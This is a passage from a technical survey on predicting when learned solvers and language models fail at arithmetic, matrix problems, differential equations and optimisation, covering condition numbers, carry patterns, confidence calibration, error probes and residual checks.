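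Unlike a forecast from κ, the formula uses only the input's length c, along with r and q, which depend on the solver and the task. It therefore gives the same forecast for all ten-digit factors and can't identify which of them will fail. But it also covers tasks where κ doesn't help, such as writing a list in reverse order. Reversing a list doesn't magnify errors, yet Gemini 2.5 Flash's fitted critical length for this task was about 61 items.

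In the noise model for addition, σ is fixed and the distance to the jump varies, whereas Raju and Netrapalli let the noise grow with length but use one threshold for every input. A forecast for individual long sums would probably need both noise that depends on the length and a distance that depends on the digits.

### Carry patterns and layout

Sums of equal length can differ greatly in difficulty, and carries account for only part of the difference. In November 2026, *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* compared three successive training stages of the open model Olmo-3-7B-Instruct on sums of two-, four- and six-digit numbers.

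The study grouped the sums by their carry pattern and counted only the responses that finished. Accuracy was highest, at 96.8% to 100%, on sums where a carry passes through every column. It was lowest, at 65.6% to 73.8%, on sums whose digits suggest carries but do not form a long chain. Ranking difficulty by the number of carries or the length of the longest chain would have put these two groups in the opposite order.

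The carry potential would also mislead in at least one case. The test set included 9999 + 1, where the thousands digit has Φ = 1.000, exactly at a jump. The noise model gives such a digit about a 50% chance of error. But 10000 is a very regular answer, and this was the only four-digit sum in the test set that the study also found in the model's public post-training data. Familiarity could therefore make the sum easy even though it is numerically delicate.

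Layout also had large effects. Putting a vertical bar between the digits of each number reduced accuracy at the final training stage from 85.9% to 56.3%. Asking for the answer's digits in reverse order reduced accuracy to 56.9% at the final stage, and from 81.6% to 22.7% at the first stage. These comparisons used different sets of sums, but differences this large are unlikely to come from sampling alone. Writing from right to left removes the need to guess carries, as Kim and No's diffusion models showed, but a language model trained almost entirely on numbers written the usual way may not be able to use this.

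A change of layout can also help. Raju and Netrapalli rewrote multiplication as a product of polynomials, so that the digit in the kth place carried the label xᵏ. With these labels, Gemini 2.5 Flash's critical length rose from about 7 digits to 16, and the model did better than Gemini 2.5 Pro did with the ordinary prompt. The numbers and their κ were the same. The labels presumably made it easier to match the right digits, which models also fail to do when they misalign two numbers in an addition.

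### Parity and the sensitivity of Boolean functions

Some sums lie far from a jump, but in other problems every input is next to one. The parity of a string of bits (0s and 1s) is 1 if the string contains an odd number of 1s and 0 otherwise, so flipping any bit changes the answer. Similarly, in modular arithmetic, which keeps only the remainder after division by a fixed number, adding 1 to a always changes the remainder of a + b on division by 7. Because every input in these problems is one step away from an input with a different answer, the distance d is the same for all inputs and 1/d cannot rank them.

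The nearest counterpart of κ for such problems is sensitivity. For a Boolean function, which takes n bits and returns one, the sensitivity at an input is the number of bits that would change the output if flipped on their own. The function's average sensitivity is the mean of this number over all inputs.

Parity has sensitivity n on every input, while the sensitivity of the majority function, which returns whichever bit is more common, depends on the input. With 101 bits, majority has sensitivity 51 when the bits split 51 to 50, which happens for about 16% of inputs, and zero otherwise, so its average is about 8. Sensitivity could therefore forecast which inputs are risky for majority, much as the carry potential does for sums, but for parity it can only indicate that the whole task is difficult.

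In *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, Hahn and Rofin (2024) prove that a transformer computing a function highly sensitive to its input, on long inputs, must sit at a very steep minimum of the training loss. Small changes to the weights there make the loss rise sharply. Training is unlikely to find such a minimum, so these functions are hard to learn. In their experiments, the minima for parity became steeper as the inputs got longer, while those for majority hardly changed.

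This claim is about learning, not about what transformers can represent. Earlier proofs that transformers cannot compute parity applied only to an idealised form of attention restricted to a single position. The known limits on what transformers with ordinary attention can compute did not explain the difficulty with parity.

According to *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (2026), the theory predicts that a task is hard if its average sensitivity grows in proportion to n. The average sensitivity of majority grows only with √n, and that of a function that depends on just k of the bits is at most k, so neither counts as hard. The prediction applies only to Boolean functions with all inputs equally likely. *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (2025) describes sensitivity as a discrete analogue of smoothness and reports that Vasudeva and colleagues extended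 it to other kinds of function. In their work, lower sensitivity was associated with flatter minima and more robust networks.

The parity of a product's tens digit is a different problem from the parity of a long string. Whether the tens digit is even depends only on the last two digits of each factor, so its sensitivity stays bounded however long the factors are. Qwen3.5-2B usually got this parity right, even when the product was wrong.

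The units digit of a sum is a remainder on division by 10, and every number in the sum affects it. Zhao and colleagues trained small transformers to add four three-digit numbers, and the networks learned the units digit last, even when the answer format put it first. They prove that no single input digit, on its own, gives any information about any digit of the answer below the thousands, so a network that starts by learning simple correlations has none to learn for those digits. When the researchers replaced the thousands digit in the training answers with a random one, the networks did not learn the lower digits, and the error rates stayed close to the 90% expected from guessing.

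Qiu and colleagues found the opposite order for sums of two five-digit numbers, where the units digit came first. The number of terms may explain the difference. Two units digits can form only 100 combinations, which a network can learn one by one, but four can form 10,000.

If a solver writes down the parity after each bit, each new value depends only on the previous value and the next bit, so each step has a sensitivity of 2 instead of n. The calculation then takes n steps, and its accuracy depends on how errors build up as n grows.

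## Confidence scores and residual checks

κ and the carry potential come from the problem alone. Once a solver has run, a user can also look at how confident the network was and at whether the answer fits the original problem. If confidence always fell on hard inputs, or if putting the answer back always exposed an error, nobody would need a forecast.

### Measures of confidence

A network that outputs tokens assigns a probability to each one. For an answer of several tokens, users usually take the arithmetic or geometric mean of these probabilities. Users can also prompt a language model to output a confidence percentage or to evaluate whether its own answer is true. A third measure is agreement, which is how often the model produces the same answer over several runs with random sampling.

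Confidence is calibrated if it matches accuracy, so that 80% of the answers given with 80% confidence are right. The expected calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of answers with similar confidence. A solver that is right 81% of the time and reports 81% confidence for every answer has an expected calibration error of zero, but its confidence can't separate right answers from wrong ones.

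### Confidence on harder arithmetic

*From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* (Ma, Schell and colleagues, 2026) tested five open models on mathematical word problems. Two of the test sets, GSM8K and GSM-Hard, contain the same kind of problem, but the numbers in GSM-Hard are much larger. The table shows the calibration error for the tokens of the final answer.

| Model | Accuracy, GSM8K | Accuracy, GSM-Hard | Calibration error, GSM8K | Calibration error, GSM-Hard |
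|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 95.8% | 81.0% | 4.2% | 19.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | 93.8% | 70.1% | 6.2% | 29.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 82.4% | 35.0% | 16.6% | 62.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1-8B | 65.0% | 32.0% | 30.4% | 63.7% |

For Qwen3-8B, accuracy and calibration error add up to 100% on both sets. The error was overconfidence, so average confidence must have been close to 100% on both, although accuracy fell by 15 points. One reason for the high confidence is that the model writes out its reasoning before it answers, so after a wrong calculation, the wrong answer follows naturally from what it has already written.

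Averaging over the whole response works better, because the probabilities tend to decline during solutions that end in a wrong answer. With the geometric mean, the calibration error on GSM-Hard fell to 12.8% for Qwen3-8B and 32.0% for Llama-3.1-8B. Randomly switching off parts of the network and measuring how much the answer probabilities changed gave errors of 2.8% and 15.2%. This method needs about five extra runs, and Ma and colleagues had to tune it for each model and test set.

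The confidence scores were also corrected by fitting a curve from confidence to accuracy, often with as few as 50 labelled examples. This reduced Llama-3.1-8B's calibration error on GSM-Hard from 62.2% to 6.4%, but the same curve raised the model's calibration error on GSM8K by about 19 points. Corrected confidence is therefore reliable only when the new problems mix easy and hard ones in similar proportions to the labelled examples, so the user still has to know how hard the new problems are.

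Stated confidence has similar faults. Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Wired for Overconfidence*, found that two language models stated too much confidence when they were wrong, and traced the excess to a small set of components in the middle and later layers. (This was not a study of arithmetic.)

Models can also be poor at recognising their own mistakes. In *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025) trained small models on written-out multiplications containing artificial errors, many of them at close carries, each followed by an admission and a correction. Gemma-3-1B recognised 83% of new artificial errors but only 20% of the errors that an ordinarily trained version of the same model had made, even though the artificial errors had covered almost all of these natural ones. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B recognised 78% of the natural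 errors but corrected only 40%, and in a quarter of cases it repeated the mistake. Checking whether a model's repeated answers agree does not catch mistakes that the model repeats.

### Confidence near a carry boundary

No published study appears to compare a network's confidence with κ or with the distance to a carry boundary. Kim and No come closest. They examined LLaDA-8B's errors on sums containing a run of 28 columns that each add up to 9. In 15 of the 17 wrong answers, the digit just to the left of the run was wrong, and the model gave those wrong digits an average probability of 96%. The model was therefore highly confident at a position where the carry potential is almost exactly at a jump, which is where the digit is most sensitive to small changes in that potential.

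These sums may not be typical. Cross-entropy training penalises a network least, on average, when its probabilities match the frequencies in the data. A network that can't work out a carry should therefore learn to split the probability between two digits, but only if such carries are common enough in training to affect the loss. Ordinary sums almost never contain runs of 28, so confidence should fall near common jumps, such as a single column that adds up to 9, and stay high near rare ones.

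Low confidence also poorly predicted which digits were wrong. In Kim and No's small models, methods that revised the least confident digits left many errors. Another method used more computation, hiding each digit of the finished answer in turn and scoring it given all the others. For a 33-digit answer, this takes 33 runs of the network per round. It nearly restored the PUMA model's accuracy but not the PAPL model's.

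### Reading errors from hidden states

The network's internal state may contain more information than its output probabilities. Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025), in *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, trained small probes on the internal state of Gemma 2 2B, an open model, as it added three-digit numbers. They used 800 sums, about half of which the model got wrong, and recorded the state at the equals sign, just before the answer. Probes on the last layers recovered the first digit of the model's answer about 92% of the time and that of the correct answer more than 90% of the time. Probes trained to detect errors were right 90% to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

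The error detectors carried over to other settings, with some loss:

| Setting | Accuracy of the best detectors |
|---|---|
| Three-digit sums | about 95% |
| Equations inside word problems, same detectors | about 85% |
| Free-form reasoning, detectors trained on sums of three- to five-digit numbers | 72% |

Results for subtraction and for a second model, Phi-3, were close to those for the original sums. Wen and colleagues reached only 82.4% on sums of three ten-digit numbers.

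These figures come from balanced sets, but errors are normally much rarer. Gemma got only 3,329 of 319,972 sums wrong, or about 1%. In 10,000 ordinary sums, a detector that is right 95% of the time on both correct and incorrect sums would flag about 99 of the 104 wrong ones and 495 correct ones, so only one flag in six would mark an actual error.

A much simpler forecast might work as well. Almost all of Gemma's errors included a wrong hundreds digit, which depends on the carry from the tens. If every error occurred where the tens digits add up to 9, a rule that flagged all such sums would catch every error and falsely flag only about a tenth of the correct sums. On a set with equal numbers of correct and incorrect sums, it would be 95% accurate. Sun and colleagues balanced their set by hundreds digit but not by tens digits, so their detectors may partly be detecting risky sums. However,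 the detectors did no better than guessing in the early layers, where another probe could already read most of the tens digits, which is evidence against this explanation. A set containing only sums whose tens digits add up to 9 would settle the question.

Correcting errors is harder than detecting them. In word problems, the detector correctly flagged 178 wrong steps, but asking the model to redo them fixed at most 21. The same approach fixed only 0.08% of errors in Wen and colleagues' longer sums.

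### Testing κ and confidence together

Charton's 50,000 matrix inversions would be a good place to compare the two predictors. Each answer consists of about 75 tokens, so the experiment needs only their probabilities and the κ of each matrix:

1. On half of the matrices, fit three rules for predicting failure, using κ alone, confidence alone, and both.
2. Compare the rules on the other half.
3. Take the wrong answers among the more confident half of all answers, and count how many have κ above the cut-off.

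The last count matters most to a user because it is the number of errors that κ would flag but confidence would miss. If the two predictors together predict errors no better than confidence alone, the network's confidence already reflects the conditioning of the problem.

The experiment should define failure in two ways, by the residual and by the error in the inverse itself. Most of Charton's failures were accurate inverses whose rounded digits left a large residual. The network could correctly assign high confidence to every digit of such an answer, and κ would then predict failure better than the confidence score only because of the scoring rule. Counting only errors of more than 5% in the inverse leaves about 900 failures, enough for the comparison.

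Matrices from unfamiliar distributions would also be worth including, because confidence scores might identify failures that κ can't, such as those on Charton's absolute-semicircle matrices, where one solver failed 99% of the time. For addition, 1/d would replace κ.

Some solvers instead derive confidence mathematically. *Probabilistic Linear Solvers for Machine Learning* (2020) describes methods that return a probability distribution for the solution of Ax = b, and names calibration as one of their main weaknesses. To improve calibration, it supplies prior information about the eigenvalues of A, which also determine κ for the symmetric positive definite systems it considers.

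### The cost of a residual check

We can check a solution x̂ of Ax = b by multiplying A by x̂ and comparing the result with b. This takes about 2n² operations, while solving the system takes about (2/3)n³. With 1,000 unknowns, solving takes over 300 times as many operations as checking.

An inverse P takes more work to check, because multiplying it by M takes about 2n³ operations, as many as a conventional inversion. Rūsiņš Freivalds's random test from the 1970s avoids this multiplication. It checks whether AB = C by comparing A(Bz) with Cz for a vector z of random 0s and 1s, which takes three matrix–vector products. If C is wrong, the two results differ at least half the time, because some row of AB − C must contain a nonzero entry d. Changing the matching entry of z from 0 to 1 changes that row's product with z by d, so at most one of the two choices can give zero. Twenty independent vectors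 reduce the chance of missing an error to about one in a million.

Learned solvers are never exactly right, so the test has to measure the size of D = PM − I. If the entries of z are random signs (±1), the average of ‖Dz‖² equals the sum of the squared entries of D. A single vector can be misleading, however. For the rounded 2 × 2 inverse that missed the identity by 107.5%, ‖Dz‖ is 118% of ‖z‖ when z = (1, 1) but only 1.6% when z = (1, −1).

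### When a wrong answer passes

For Ax = b, a small residual means only that x̂ solves a nearby problem, as the answer (2, 0) did in the opening section. To certify the answer, a user also needs an upper bound on κ. A backward error of 0.01% guarantees an answer within 5% of the true solution at κ = 200, but allows a forward error of 100% or more at κ = 10,000. Inverses are an exception, because the relative error of a computed inverse P of M is never larger than the norm of the residual PM − I.

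Checks that test only part of the answer take less computation but miss more errors. The eigenvalues of a matrix must add up to its trace, the sum of its diagonal entries. The eigenvalues of [[2, 1], [1, 2]] are 3 and 1, but 2 and 2 also add up to the trace, 4. For a 5 × 5 matrix, the trace gives one equation for five unknowns. Agarwal and colleagues list no typical failure for computing the trace even at that size, so a language model can easily invent eigenvalues that add up correctly. Nearly half of the guesses they examined had the correct sum.

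Even a perfect check of the eigenvalues would miss nearly all of the diagonalisation failures of Charton's solver, because only the eigenvectors were wrong in those cases.

Arithmetic has similar partial checks. Casting out nines compares remainders on division by 9, which can be found by adding up digits. It catches any sum with one digit off by one. But multiplying a number by 10 doesn't change its remainder, so the check accepts every answer that is correct except that the model shifted one number to the left before adding. Such misalignments were one of the two main types of error that Bie and colleagues found in long additions. Checking whether a product is correctly odd or even is weaker still. *Close enough?* found that when Qwen3.5-2B got the units digit of a product wrong, the digit had the right parity 89.8% of the time.

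### Repairing an answer with its residual

The residual can also improve the answer. If r = b − Ax̂, the exact correction is A⁻¹r, since x̂ + A⁻¹r = x. Iterative refinement gives r to the solver as a new right-hand side, adds the output to x̂, and repeats. If the solver's relative forward error is at most q for every right-hand side, each round multiplies the remaining error by at most q. The method converges if q is below 1, and a solver with an error of 10% needs six runs to reach one part in a million.

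If the backward error never exceeds η, the error rule guarantees that q is below 1 when κη is below 1/3. For η = 0.1%, that allows κ up to about 330, whereas a single run is guaranteed to meet a 5% tolerance only for κ up to about 25.

A learned solver may not meet these conditions in practice. The residual shrinks every round and soon becomes smaller than those in the training data, so the user should rescale it before each run and undo the scaling afterwards. Its direction may also differ from those in the training data. The program must also compute r with more precision than the solver has, because errors in r carry over into the correction. *Iterative Refinement Neural Operators are Learned Fixed-Point Solvers* (2026) also requires the network's bias to be small. If each round adds a fixed error β, the iteration can stall at an error of β/(1 − q).

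*RINS* (2026) reports the residual left after a single correction on ten systems from Poisson's equation, which describes steady heat flow, among other things. Learned methods left a residual of 8% to 21% of b, while a thorough conventional approximation left 0.2%. If every correction were equally effective, the best learned method would need six to reduce the residual to one millionth of b, and the conventional one would need three. Later corrections usually achieve less because the easy components of the error disappear first.

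In several of these learned methods, the network supplies only the direction of the correction and a least-squares formula sets its length, so the residual can't grow however bad the network's output is. *An overview of machine learning-enhanced iterative methods* (2026) notes that a network is not a fixed matrix, so some standard iterative methods need modification before they can use one. *Error-Conditioned Neural Solvers* (2026) trains a separate network that takes the residual as input and outputs corrections.

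For an approximate inverse P of M, the corresponding step is Newton's iteration, which one can write as

R = I − PM, then P ← P + RP.

Each step squares R, so the method converges if the norm of R is less than 1. *Fast and Stable Triangular Inversion for Delta-Rule Linear Transformers* (2026) uses this method for inversions inside language models and finds that one step, which takes two matrix products, can greatly improve accuracy. *When Good Enough Is Optimal* (2026) needed two or three steps of a similar method.

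Whether the refinement step works depends on the residual, not on how close P is to the true inverse. The rounded 2 × 2 inverse has entries accurate to 0.3%, but its residual matrix R has an eigenvalue of about 1.08, so refinement makes it worse. The alternative has entries that are wrong by 4% to 6%, but its residual is 5.3%, and one round of refinement reduces that to 0.3%. Many of the failures Charton reported had accurate entries, but refinement would repair only those with a small enough residual.

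### What a forecast is still good for

| Method | When available | Extra cost | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| κ | Before the solver runs | (4/3)n³ operations for the exact value, fewer for an estimate | Errors on unfamiliar or well-conditioned inputs |
| Confidence | With the answer | None for token probabilities | Confident errors |
| Error probe | Just before the answer | Labelled examples and access to the internal state | Errors in settings unlike its training |
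| Residual | After the answer | 2n² operations | Large errors when κ is large |
| Trace or casting out nines | After the answer | A few additions | Any error that preserves the quantity checked |

Charton concluded that predicting failures is "of little practical interest" in linear algebra because a few matrix multiplications can check the answer. His results support this. Trusting the solver only when κ is below 62 would send about 5,400 of the 50,000 matrices to a conventional routine and leave 560 failures among the rest. Running the solver on every matrix and checking the residuals would send 5,500 to the conventional routine and leave no failures by the same test. For a single matrix, finding κ takes more computation than solving the system.

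Using κ is more practical when it is already known or takes little computation to obtain. A user who solves many systems with the same matrix needs to compute κ only once. For some problems, theory gives an upper bound on κ, such as 1 + N/λ for the kernel systems that Yan and colleagues studied. A rough estimate is also enough to choose the right solver for a matrix. Carson and Chen mention an earlier machine-learning method that was less accurate than classical estimators but could separate well-conditioned matrices from ill-conditioned ones.

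A forecast can also help choose the precision. According to Carson and Chen, software can often use fewer digits in some steps when solving a well-conditioned system. For a learned inverse scored by its residual, each tenfold increase in κ requires about one more correct digit. Adding digits to the encoding in advance is much easier than retraining a solver after it fails.

Forecasts are probably most useful for deciding what to test. Random test sets contain few hard cases. About 11% of Charton's matrices had κ above 62, so only about 0.1% would have κ above 6,000. The same problem affects calibration. A random sample of 50 of Gemma's three-digit sums would contain no errors about 59% of the time, and a sample without errors cannot reveal overconfidence. Ma and colleagues found that calibration needed fewer examples on GSM-Hard than on the easier sets because the hard problems exposed more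 confident errors, and they suggest considering this when choosing calibration examples. Both κ and the carry potential could help select hard examples before anyone runs the solver.

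## Simulations, programs and proofs: how far the method carries over

Predicting failures from the problem alone requires three conditions. There must be a way to measure the distance between problems. As the problem changes, the answer must either change continuously, like the solution of a linear system, or jump at boundaries that one can locate, like the digits of a sum. The solver's own error must also be about the same size on every input. Simulations of physical systems meet the first two conditions almost as well as matrix problems do, while formal proofs meet hardly any of the three.

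### Error bounds for differential equations

A differential equation describes how a quantity such as temperature varies over space or time. Its solution is a function. A learned solver for such equations, usually called a neural operator, takes one function as input, such as a load or a starting state, and outputs another. The residual is again what remains when the output û is substituted into the equation.

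Take Poisson's equation in one dimension, −u″ = a between 0 and 1, with u = 0 at both ends. If û leaves the residual r = −û″ − a, then the error e = û − u satisfies −e″ = r. Suppose that |r| never exceeds ε and that û misses the end values by at most δ. The function φ(x) = x(1 − x)/2 satisfies −φ″ = 1 and never exceeds 1/8. Both δ + εφ + e and δ + εφ − e are then at least zero at the ends and never curve upwards in between, so they cannot fall below zero anywhere. This gives

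|û − u| ≤ ε/8 + δ.

The 1/8 is the equation's stability constant. It depends only on the problem and corresponds to the size of A⁻¹ for a linear system.

The bound holds only if ε bounds the residual at every point, and a residual measured at sample points may miss larger values between them. *Transferability of Learned States in Neural PDE Solvers* (2026) gives an extreme case. The solution of −u″ = π² sin πx is sin πx, but the function sin πx + sin mπx also has zero residual at every multiple of 1/m, and its relative error is 100%. According to *Rigorous Error Certification for Neural PDE Solvers* (2026), sampled residuals are enough if the points are dense and the network provably belongs to a suitably restricted (compact) family of functions.

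Hsiang, George and Anandkumar (2026), in *Function-Space Certification for Neural Operators*, instead bound the residual between the points by passing upper and lower limits through every layer of the network. They then use each equation's stability constant to convert the residual bound into an error bound. Each row below describes one network on one input. The Burgers row uses a root-mean-square measure, and the others use the largest value.

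| Equation | Certified residual | Error bound | Actual error | Bound ÷ actual error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisson, one dimension | 0.11 | 0.016 | 0.0031 | 5 |
| Poisson, two dimensions | 2.9 | 0.37 | 0.0049 | 76 |
| Burgers (fluid flow) | 0.27 | 1.02 | 0.0024 | 430 |
| Helmholtz (waves) | 0.28 | 18 | 0.0007 | 26,000 |

The first bound is close enough to be useful. In two dimensions the stability constant is still 1/8, but second derivatives magnify short ripples. An error of 0.0049 in ripples a quarter of the domain long would produce a residual of about 3, roughly what Hsiang and colleagues certified. A smooth bulge about 0.2 high could produce an equally large residual, so no bound based only on the residual's size could be below 0.2.

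The Helmholtz equation, −u″ − k²u = a, has a resonance. An error component with wavenumber ω (the number of radians per unit length) leaves a residual ω² − k² times its own size, so components with ω close to k leave very little residual. The bound must cover the case where the whole residual comes from those components.

Ranking these four networks by the stability constant alone would have predicted their errors poorly. The constant is about 64 for the Helmholtz problem, yet that network had the smallest error. Four inputs are too few to establish a pattern, and the solutions may differ in size, but a sensitive equation doesn't have to produce a large error.

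A lower residual can also come with a larger error. *Error-Conditioned Neural Solvers* reports tests of a network called PINO on Kolmogorov flow, a standard model of turbulence. Optimising PINO further on each test problem cut its mean squared residual from 3.49 to 0.048 but raised its error from 8% to 21%. The paper's own solver had a residual of 0.25 and an error of 0.8%, so choosing the solver with the lower residual would have meant choosing the optimised PINO, which was less accurate. On the Helmholtz equation, the same optimisation slightly reduced PINO's error at wavenumber 1 but increased it at wavenumber 3, even though the residual fell there too.

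*Variationally correct physics-informed operator learning for nonlinear partial differential equations* (2026) proves that, near a solution, the residual and the error stay within constant factors of each other if the linearised equation is stable and changes smoothly. The residual can then be a reliable guide to the error, which the paper measures in a norm that includes the flux or stress as well as the solution. The constants depend on the equation, however, and can become useless if the linearised equation is too weakly stable. *Transferability of Learned States in Neural PDE Solvers* constructs a solvable equation where an answer with a 100% error has a relative residual below 10⁻⁹.

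### Simulations that run forward in time

In a simulation, each time step inherits the errors of the steps before it. Hillebrecht and Unger (2022), in *Certified machine learning*, bound the error at time t by

Me^(ωt) ζ₀ + ∫₀ᵗ Me^(ω(t−s)) ζ(s) ds.

Here ζ₀ bounds the error in the starting state, ζ(s) bounds the residual at time s, and M and ω describe how fast disturbances can grow under the equation. For heat flow, ω is negative, so old errors fade. In a fluid-flow test using the Navier–Stokes equations, the estimate was about 100 times the actual error. It was also no longer strictly guaranteed, because the network conserved the fluid's volume only approximately.

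*Learning Implicit Solves for Dynamic Simulations* (Kaewnuratchadasorn, Wang and Nie, 2026) uses a network for only one part of each time step in simulations of vibrating solids. The simulations use the Newmark method, a standard scheme that turns each step into the static problem of finding the displacement at which the material's restoring force balances a known load. The network learns from examples to solve these static problems, and ordinary formulas then update the velocity and acceleration.

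If the restoring force is proportional to the displacement, the static problem is a linear system Hu = F, where H combines the material's stiffness with a term for its inertia. Suppose that vᵀHv is at least μ‖v‖² for every vector v. If the network's answer is off by d, its residual is ρ = Hd, and

μ‖d‖² ≤ dᵀHd = dᵀρ ≤ ‖d‖‖ρ‖, so ‖d‖ ≤ ‖ρ‖/μ.

A user can find a valid μ without solving anything. With no damping and the usual settings, μ is 4/Δt² times the smallest mass in the model, where Δt is the time step. For a material that softens as it deforms, the user has to subtract the softening from this value. If the result is not positive, there is no bound.

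Kaewnuratchadasorn and colleagues also prove a bound that doesn't use the residual. The error of one solve is at most

ε + (L_G + L_S) × (distance from the input to the training examples),

where ε is the network's largest error on the range of inputs covered in training. L_S and L_G are the greatest rates at which the exact solution and the network's output can change with the input. L_S is an absolute condition number, so this formula combines the problem's sensitivity with its unfamiliarity to the network. For a single static problem, it would be a true forecast. The difficulty is finding a useful value for L_G, since bounds on how a network responds to changes in its input tend to loosen rapidly as layers are added.

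The experiments suggest that unfamiliar inputs can increase error in some cases. In a one-dimensional benchmark, larger forces than usual raised the error from 0.45% to 12.2% for one type of network and from 0.36% to 3.3% for another. In a two-dimensional benchmark, they made little difference.

The accuracy of a long run depends on whether errors grow or shrink between steps. If each step could magnify the existing error by 1%, the bound on an early error would grow about 21,000-fold in 1,000 steps. In a damped linear solid with a fixed time step, old errors decay, and Kaewnuratchadasorn and colleagues prove that the total error stays below a limit that doesn't depend on the number of steps. In their test of a million steps, the error over the whole run was 0.58%.

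However, shortening the time step Δt can also increase the error. Suppose the network's displacement is wrong by the same small amount b at every step. In a vibration with angular frequency ω, the final error is then about 4b/(ωΔt)² when Δt is small, so halving the time step quadruples it. If the residual stays the same rather than the displacement error, halving the time step can reduce the error of each solve to about a quarter. A user therefore has to measure how the network's error changes with the time step.

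These error bounds are useless for chaotic systems because they grow exponentially with time, but the residual can still show that a solver has failed. Hsiang and colleagues ran a network for 25 steps on the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation, a standard example of chaos. The certified residual stayed below 10 for the first eight steps, then jumped to about 100,000 around steps 9 to 11, when the predicted solution developed sharp features.

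Global weather forecasting lacks even a residual of this kind, because no known closed-form equation governs the whole system. Hsiang and colleagues could certify that a large weather model's temperature forecast stayed below 47.24 °C everywhere in California, including between its grid points, but not that the forecast was right.

### Linear programming

A linear program maximises or minimises a linear expression, such as a factory's profit, subject to linear inequalities, such as limits on its materials. It is infeasible, meaning it has no solution, if the inequalities contradict one another. James Renegar based a condition number on the distance to infeasibility. For a system of inequalities with matrix A that has a solution for every right-hand side, this distance is the size of the smallest change to A that leaves some right-hand side without a solution. The condition number is ‖A‖ divided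 by this distance, as *Equivalence and invariance of the chi and Hoffman constants of a matrix* (2019) sets out.

The condition number of a complete linear program also accounts for changes to the limits and the objective. For example, the constraints x ≥ 1 and x ≤ 1.01 leave a gap of 0.01. They contain four numbers, the two limits and the two coefficients of x (both 1), and changing each by about 0.0025 closes the gap. The condition number is therefore about 400, almost the same as κ for the 2 × 2 system in the opening section.

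Conventional solvers can handle large condition numbers well. According to *Smoothed Analysis of Interior-Point Algorithms*, Renegar proved that an interior-point method, which approaches the best point through the inside of the permitted region, needs a number of operations that grows only with the logarithm of the condition number.

Renegar's number does not capture every way a learned solver can fail. Suppose the task is to maximise x + cy, where x and y are at least 0 and add up to at most 1. If c is slightly below 1, the best point is (1, 0), and if c is slightly above 1, it is (0, 1). The best value hardly changes and the program is far from infeasible, so Renegar's number stays small even though the best point moves from one corner to another. Predicting the failures of a solver that outputs the point would also require measuring the distance to a tie between corners, which resembles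 the distance to a carry in addition.

No one appears to have tested either measure on a learned optimiser. The closest evidence comes from *IPM-LSTM* (2024), which uses a recurrent network to approximately solve the linear systems that arise inside an interior-point method. The paper reports that the network performs worse when condition numbers are large, and attributes this to the network imitating a simple iterative method whose speed depends on the condition number. Preconditioning reduced the condition numbers considerably, and running the network for more steps reduced the residual.

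Some recent designs make such forecasts less important. In *AHEAD* (2026), a network chooses only the step sizes for the early part of a run, and a conventional solver continues from there. A poor choice should slow the run but not make it less accurate. For a design like this, a condition number would have to predict running time, which is closer to what Renegar's theorem describes.

### Inputs that make numerical programs fail

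An ordinary numerical program takes numbers in and gives numbers out, so there is a natural way to measure the distance between two inputs. But the program may branch, using one formula below a threshold and another above it, and a rounding error near the threshold can then select the wrong formula. Researchers have tried using language models to search for inputs that cause large rounding errors.

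Nguyen, Sundararajah and Gulzar (2026), in *Assessing Large Language Models for Stabilizing Numerical Expressions in Scientific Software*, gave four language models the code of 21 numerical routines and asked them for inputs that would make the usual 64-bit result as inaccurate as possible. For up to an hour, a program ran each suggestion in 64-bit and 256-bit arithmetic and reported the best result so far to the model. The paper compares the models with FPGen, a conventional tool that analyses the paths a program can take. The best language model found the largest error for nine routines, FPGen for another nine, and the two were about level on the other three.

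The models did surprisingly badly on some of the simplest routines, such as sums and dot products. A sum has a high condition number when large terms cancel, so those are the inputs to look for. In 64-bit arithmetic, for example, 10¹⁶ + 1 − 10¹⁶ gives 0 instead of 1, an error of 100%. FPGen and the small model Phi-4 both reached an error of 100% on summation, but Claude Opus 4.8 reached only 0.5%.

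On some complicated routines the models did far better than FPGen. Phi-4 and GPT-OSS found inputs that produced relative errors of around 10²² in a matrix factorisation, while FPGen found none that produced errors above 10⁻¹³. Relative errors this large can arise when the true value is almost zero, as Nguyen and colleagues note for one of the statistical routines.

The study measured only forward errors, so it does not show whether a large error came from an ill-conditioned input or an unstable routine. Comparing each error with the condition number at that input would distinguish these causes. It would also show whether a direct search for large condition numbers, without a language model, finds the same inputs.

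Nguyen and colleagues also asked the models to rewrite 2,037 expressions to lose less accuracy. Herbie, a conventional tool, improved 93.7% of them, and the four models together improved 67.2%. But the models improved 79 of the 129 expressions that Herbie could not, usually by applying a known identity to the whole expression. In one example, Claude Opus 4.8 replaced 1 − cos u, which loses accuracy when u is small, with 2 sin²(u/2).

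### Proofs and ordinary programs

A proof checker is a program that verifies every step of a formal proof and either accepts or rejects the proof. The verdict is the same whether a rejected proof contains a typing error or a hopeless idea. Statements also have no standard distance between them. Deleting the single word "not" reverses a statement's meaning, while a change of notation can replace every symbol without changing the meaning.

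The nearest counterpart of backward error is the smallest change to the statement that would make the given proof correct. Suppose someone claims that n² + n + 41 is prime for every whole number n ≥ 0, and tries to prove it by checking the first forty cases. The claim fails at n = 40, where the value is 41². Adding the condition "n is less than 40" makes the proof correct. For an ordinary program, the corresponding change is to its specification, the description of what it should do. A sorting program that crashes on an empty list is correct for a specification that excludes empty lists.

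These two repairs look equally small as written, but one excludes a single input and the other leaves only forty cases out of infinitely many. The definition also allows adding the condition "n is less than 0" to the claim about primes, which makes the claim true only because no cases remain. A usable measure would have to rule out such conditions and account for how many cases each change removes.

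Language models sometimes solve a neighbouring problem in this sense. In Nguyen and colleagues' study, Claude Opus 4.8 removed all the conditions from an expression in about 15% of its rewrites. Such a rewrite may be correct on one branch of the original expression and wrong on the others.

A formal check would catch such a change if the specification is right. Most ordinary programs have tests instead, which have the same weakness as residuals at sample points, because a program can pass every test and still fail on inputs they don't cover.

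### Small edits to mathematics problems

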